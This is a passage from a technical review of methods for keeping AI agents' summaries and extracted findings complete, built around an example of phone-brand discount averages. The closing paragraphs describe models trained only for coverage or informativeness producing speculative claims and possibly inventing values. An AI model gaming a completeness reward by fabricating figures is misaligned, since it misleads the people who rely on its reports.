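Changing the output format may reduce omissions more than changing the wording of the instructions. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, advise against relying on words such as "carefully", which they say have little effect, and recommend a template with named fields. In the phone example, each row could have fields for the brand, its average discount and the source of the figure, because an empty field is much easier to spot than a missing clause.

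A template mainly protects against missing details. If the agent decides how many rows to fill in, it can complete the rows for brands H and A and still leave out the other six.

### Listing the items before writing

Chen and Fleming argue that a model writing freely gets no signal when a list is complete, so it can miss some items and repeat others even with unlimited room. A length limit makes this worse, because the model may stop before it has written down everything it found.

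Their system, EVE, makes the list first. They tested it on 100 patents for technical systems. The first task was to name all the components of a certain kind, such as sensors. EVE uses up to four prompts, each of which asks for the complete list in a different way. One might ask for the sensors that the text names, and another for those that a control loop would need. EVE then pools the answers, asks up to four validation questions about each candidate, and keeps the candidates that get at least half the votes.

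These are the averages for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Procedure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One extraction prompt | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two extraction prompts | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| Three extraction prompts | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| Four extraction prompts | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four extraction prompts, four validation questions | 81.4% | 73.8% |

With four prompts and no validation, about five in six listed items were wrong or repeated. Many were repeats, because a patent may call the same part a "front radar" in one place and an "obstacle detection sensor" in another. Validation removed most of these but also removed some real components. Chen and Fleming give 92% recall and 73.8% precision as the system's limits, but no single setting reached both. The full procedure beat a single prompt by about 16 percentage points on both recall and precision.

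Repeating the extraction has a limit that matters for the phone example. If each prompt found a component with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share found by at least one of *m* prompts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

With *p* = 0.656, two prompts should find 88.2% of the components, which is very close to the actual result. Four should find 98.6%, but they found only 92.1%. Some components were evidently hard to find with any of the prompts. Similarly, if an extraction agent leaves out brand F because middling values seem unimportant, running it again may well produce the same omission.

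In EVE's last stage, a program combines the listed components into every possible case, and the model describes the cases one by one. The models described about four safety problems per patent when Chen and Fleming simply asked for all of them, and an average of 111 when the program supplied the cases. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a more complete answer, because every wrongly listed component adds more cases. One model produced 220 cases per patent, while the other three produced 78 to 87.

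A list of key facts is less useful if the model can leave them out of the summary. Liu and colleagues also tried prompting a model to list key facts and then write a summary based on them. The resulting summaries scored considerably lower for overall quality than those of the model they had trained. With the prompt, the model still determined which facts went into the summary, whereas EVE's program goes through the whole list.

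Extraction and validation take many more calls to the model. Four extraction prompts, plus four validation questions for each of eight candidates, would take 36 calls. Two extraction prompts gave most of the improvement in recall, so using only two is reasonable. For the phone data, the code output already contains the list of brands, and a program can read it without calling a model.

### Keeping exact values outside the prose

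A complete list of names is little help if the values get lost when the model turns them into sentences. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana had four models compress a collection of invented drug measurements. They then asked for individual values, with only the summary to go on:

| Model | No compression | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
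| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

Three of the four models lost most of the facts when they only halved the text. Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss comes from storing facts as prose, not from any particular model. Their conclusion is convincing for high compression but not for halving the text, because Claude Opus kept 80% of the facts at that level. The facts followed much the same sentence pattern, so a model could probably have halved the text by removing repeated words.

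The individual figures are also rough. GPT-5.4 did better at 5 times compression than at 2 times. In a separate run at 36.7 times, Claude answered 8 of 20 questions correctly, but the summary can't have kept 40% of all 2,000 facts. It was about 3,000 characters long, so keeping 800 facts would leave fewer than four characters for each. Claude said it didn't have the information for the other 12 questions and made up no values.

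Zahn and Chana's remedy is to store each fact as a separate record, called a Knowledge Object, with a subject, a predicate (the property), a value and its source. Brand F's record would be "brand F, average discount, 11.5%", with a link to the code output. When a user asks a question, a small model identifies the subject and predicate, a program looks up the record, and a larger model words the answer.

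This worked every time with clearly worded questions and 80% of the time when the question named the property in an unusual way. A lookup costs about $0.002, while putting 7,000 facts into the prompt costs $0.57 per question.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the records hold the original facts and the summaries don't. A program can copy facts from a table into the store, but a language model that has to pick them out of a conversation could leave out brand F. The lookup also finds only one fact at a time. The colleague who wants every brand above 10% needs a search across all eight records, which an ordinary database can do easily.

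For a single analytical answer, passing on the whole table may be even simpler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts in its prompt, so it should handle eight averages easily.

#### A list of permitted figures

A program can also control which numbers go into a text. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that runs experiments and drafts papers about them. Before drafting, SAGE lists the measurements and comparisons that the results tables may contain. After drafting, a program compares every number in those tables with the measured values, allowing a 1% difference for rounding, and replaces any number it can't match with dashes.

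This check is good at catching invented numbers but doesn't catch omissions. A table with only brands H and A would pass. A table that gave F's average as 11.6% instead of 11.5% would also pass, because the difference is less than 1% of the value.

The check can itself create omissions. A bug in how it read commas turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and blanked 24 genuine values in one paper before Ma and colleagues fixed it. They also found papers whose prose gave a number that the program had removed from the table.

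The same list could help with completeness if SAGE treated the figures as required instead of permitted. The program would then search the draft for each measured value and report the ones it couldn't find. This would be a small change to the code, but someone would have to decide which of an experiment's many numbers belong on the list.

### Checking the summary and repairing it

Brach and colleagues tested a method for finding and filling gaps in summaries. A model first writes an ordinary summary. It then generates questions and answers from the source and tries to answer the questions from the summary alone. Next, the model is given the questions it got wrong, along with the source and the summary, and rewrites the summary to cover them. After several rounds, the method uses a separate set of questions to choose which version to keep.

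In the quiz test where ordinary and chain-of-density summaries both scored 0.73, the repaired summaries scored 0.80. The full source text scored only 0.76, perhaps because it gave the model more irrelevant material to read. Ten rounds with one question each worked better than 50 questions at once. The model's own questions were about as useful as those that came with the datasets.

The scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, and a model may know some quiz answers without reading anything, so the scores only loosely measure what the summary contains. A test on invented data would be stricter, because no model could already know brand F's average discount in an invented table.

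The method also takes many calls to the model. Brach and colleagues estimate that people have to consult a summary about 14 times before the shorter text saves as many tokens as the repairs used. People probably consult most findings in an analyst's notes less often than that, so the reason to repair them would be completeness rather than saving tokens.

Specific questions seem to be important. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human summaries were still more informative than the models' summaries even when the researchers prompted the models to correct their own work. For tables, a program can use a template to write one question for each row, such as "What is brand F's average discount?" Where there is no table, an omission detector like those of Lin and colleagues or Karkehabadi and colleagues could point to possible gaps.

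A tool also needs a plan for summaries that fail the check. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) describe their own company's product, which compacts agents' histories. It checks identifiers, file paths, error messages and numbers against the source and removes any that the source doesn't contain. If a summary written in the background fails the check, the product discards it. An extraction tool could do the same and show the analyst the full answer.

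In long software-repair sessions, an agent solved 52.9% of tasks with this tool and 41.2% without any compaction. VG and PS attribute the improvement mainly to shorter histories, which left the model more room to reason. They didn't test the summaries without the check, so the result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

Writing each summary took a median of 161 seconds, and the benefit disappeared in sessions limited to 45 minutes. Most of that delay probably comes from having a reasoning model write the summary. A program could compare eight names and eight numbers almost instantly.

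### The phone example, repaired

The phone example needs only a simple version of these four remedies. The user asked for the average discount of *each* brand, so a program reads the brand names from the code output and creates a row for each one. It then copies the eight averages into the rows. The model writes a headline and a note of anything left out. Finally, the program compares the names and values with the code output again, including those in the headline. The finished record might look like this:

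| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | The average discount of each brand |
| Headline | Brand H gives the largest average discount (19.6%) and brand A the smallest (4.1%). |
| All values | A 4.1%, B 6.0%, C 7.2%, D 7.9%, E 8.3%, F 11.5%, G 12.4%, H 19.6% |
| Check | All 8 brands in the code output are here, with matching values. |
| Left out | The bar chart and the code. The answer doesn't give the number of listings behind each average. |

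The colleague with the 10% threshold can now pick out F, G and H. Item recall rises from 2 out of 8 to 8 out of 8, even though the headline is still the line the extraction agent originally wrote. The same procedure would keep the ten film titles. However, nobody appears to have tested it on real analytical answers, some of which would be harder to handle.

The program has to find the table that answers the request, which is easier if the tool extracts from each reply separately, as in block-wise summarising. An answer that explains in prose why sales fell has no rows to copy, so a model would have to list the points and might miss some, as the models did with the patents. The procedure also can't supply a breakdown that the chatbot never calculated. Getting that breakdown takes more analysis, perhaps by several agents exploring the data in parallel.

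The other drawback is that the record is more than four times as long as the original line, and thirty records like it would contain 240 averages. A reader who wants only the main result would have to skip most of them. Extra text can also make a gap harder to notice, as may have happened in Virk and Liu's small survey, where fewer people noticed a fault when the explanation came with alternative methods.

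A sensible compromise is to show the headline and the note, and hide the values until the reader opens them. InsightLens already hides code and its output this way. If the table covered 800 brands, the record could show five and state that the other 795 are in the linked output. Another agent could receive all the values when there are eight, and search a database when there are thousands.

### Links back to the evidence

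Readers can recover values that the agent left out if each finding links to the original reply. InsightLens provides such links. In its user study, twelve analysts recorded about 11 findings per session with the full system and about 7 with the plain chat. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to the time people saved in locating findings and their evidence.

These figures measure how much the analysts recorded, not how complete the agent's list was. Calculating the agent's coverage would require counting all the findings in the chatbot's replies, which the study's measures did not include. For example, an analyst who saved the line about brands H and A would have added one finding to the total, whether or not the line included the other six brands.

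The analysts also explored about three more columns of data per session with InsightLens, so they probably had more findings to choose from. The full system combined the links with an overview of the conversation and a map of topics, so the study can't show which feature helped most.

The system may still have reduced the analysts' own omissions. One analyst liked the dots below each message because they reminded him of findings he had missed. But the dots can only point to findings that the agent extracted.

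In the technical test, the agent linked 92 of its 104 findings to correct evidence. Of the other 12, five had no code or code output, and seven had an explanation that didn't fit the finding. Even a correct link can be too narrow to show what is missing. In the phone example, a link to the whole table would be better, because a reader who clicked to confirm H's 19.6% would also see the other brands.

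Citations in ordinary summaries have the same weakness. They help readers confirm what a summary contains, but not find what it leaves out. In *sui-1*, the cited summaries scored 0.905 for factual accuracy when users asked for short formats, but these formats had lower coverage than other formats.

InsightLens also scores findings by interestingness. Using such scores to rank a complete list could make longer lists easier to read. One analyst used them to dismiss a trivial finding that had come from an accidental query.

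### Training models to keep more

Developers can also train a model to write fuller summaries. The difficulty is deciding what to reward, because there is rarely a perfect summary to copy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, reward a summary if another model can use it to restore missing parts of the source. They hide about half of an agent's history in blocks of roughly 512 tokens and give the second model the summary and the remaining text. A judge scores the restored blocks for recall and precision. The reward is

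average (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length / maximum length),

where λ sets the penalty for length.

Nothing in this reward favours striking facts. If a hidden block contained the eight averages, brand F's should count about as much as brand H's. The length penalty favours leaving facts out, so the setting of λ matters a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with two billion parameters, then let other agents work from its summaries:

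| What the agent works from | Web research, F1 score | Cost per task | Software repair, tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | $0.170 | 63% | $0.286 |
| SumOne's summaries | 0.48 | $0.038 | 59% | $0.071 |
| The agent's own summaries | 0.44 | $0.044 | 56% | $0.082 |
| Summaries by the untrained small model | 0.29 | $0.031 | 51% | $0.073 |

The trained and untrained versions used the same prompt, so the training helped. Some of the benefit in software repair may come from SumOne's longer summaries, which kept 31% of the text, compared with 23% for the untrained model's.

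Results were much weaker on questions about long conversations. These questions are closer to what a colleague might ask about a saved finding. SumOne scored 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the untrained model and 0.77 for the full history, so training recovered only a little of what the summaries had lost.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes training a summariser to keep what another model still needs to solve a problem. The summaries improved on every quality measure, although the reward didn't include any of them. This approach suits an agent in the middle of a task better than it suits notes that people will use later, because it could drop details such as brand F's average, which nobody needs until the colleague asks about the 10% threshold.

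Liu and colleagues reward completeness more directly, by training models to favour a high ratio of completeness to conciseness when the prompt asks for a complete summary. Five people compared pairs of summaries with the same number of sentences and chose the one written under the more complete setting 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, by a second scoring method, nearly all the models still leaned towards conciseness when the prompt asked for completeness, though the training reduced this problem for two of the three model families.

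Rewarding only completeness can make summaries worse in other ways. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), models rewarded only for topic coverage gained coverage but lost precision. A reward that combined coverage and precision gave better summaries overall. *MaxIM* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward for informativeness. Without a second reward for consistency, the model made more speculative claims, and its contradiction rate was 6.48%, compared with 4.27% when both rewards were used.

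An extraction agent trained only to fill every row might therefore invent an average for a brand with no listings, while a program that copies values from the code output would leave the row empty.
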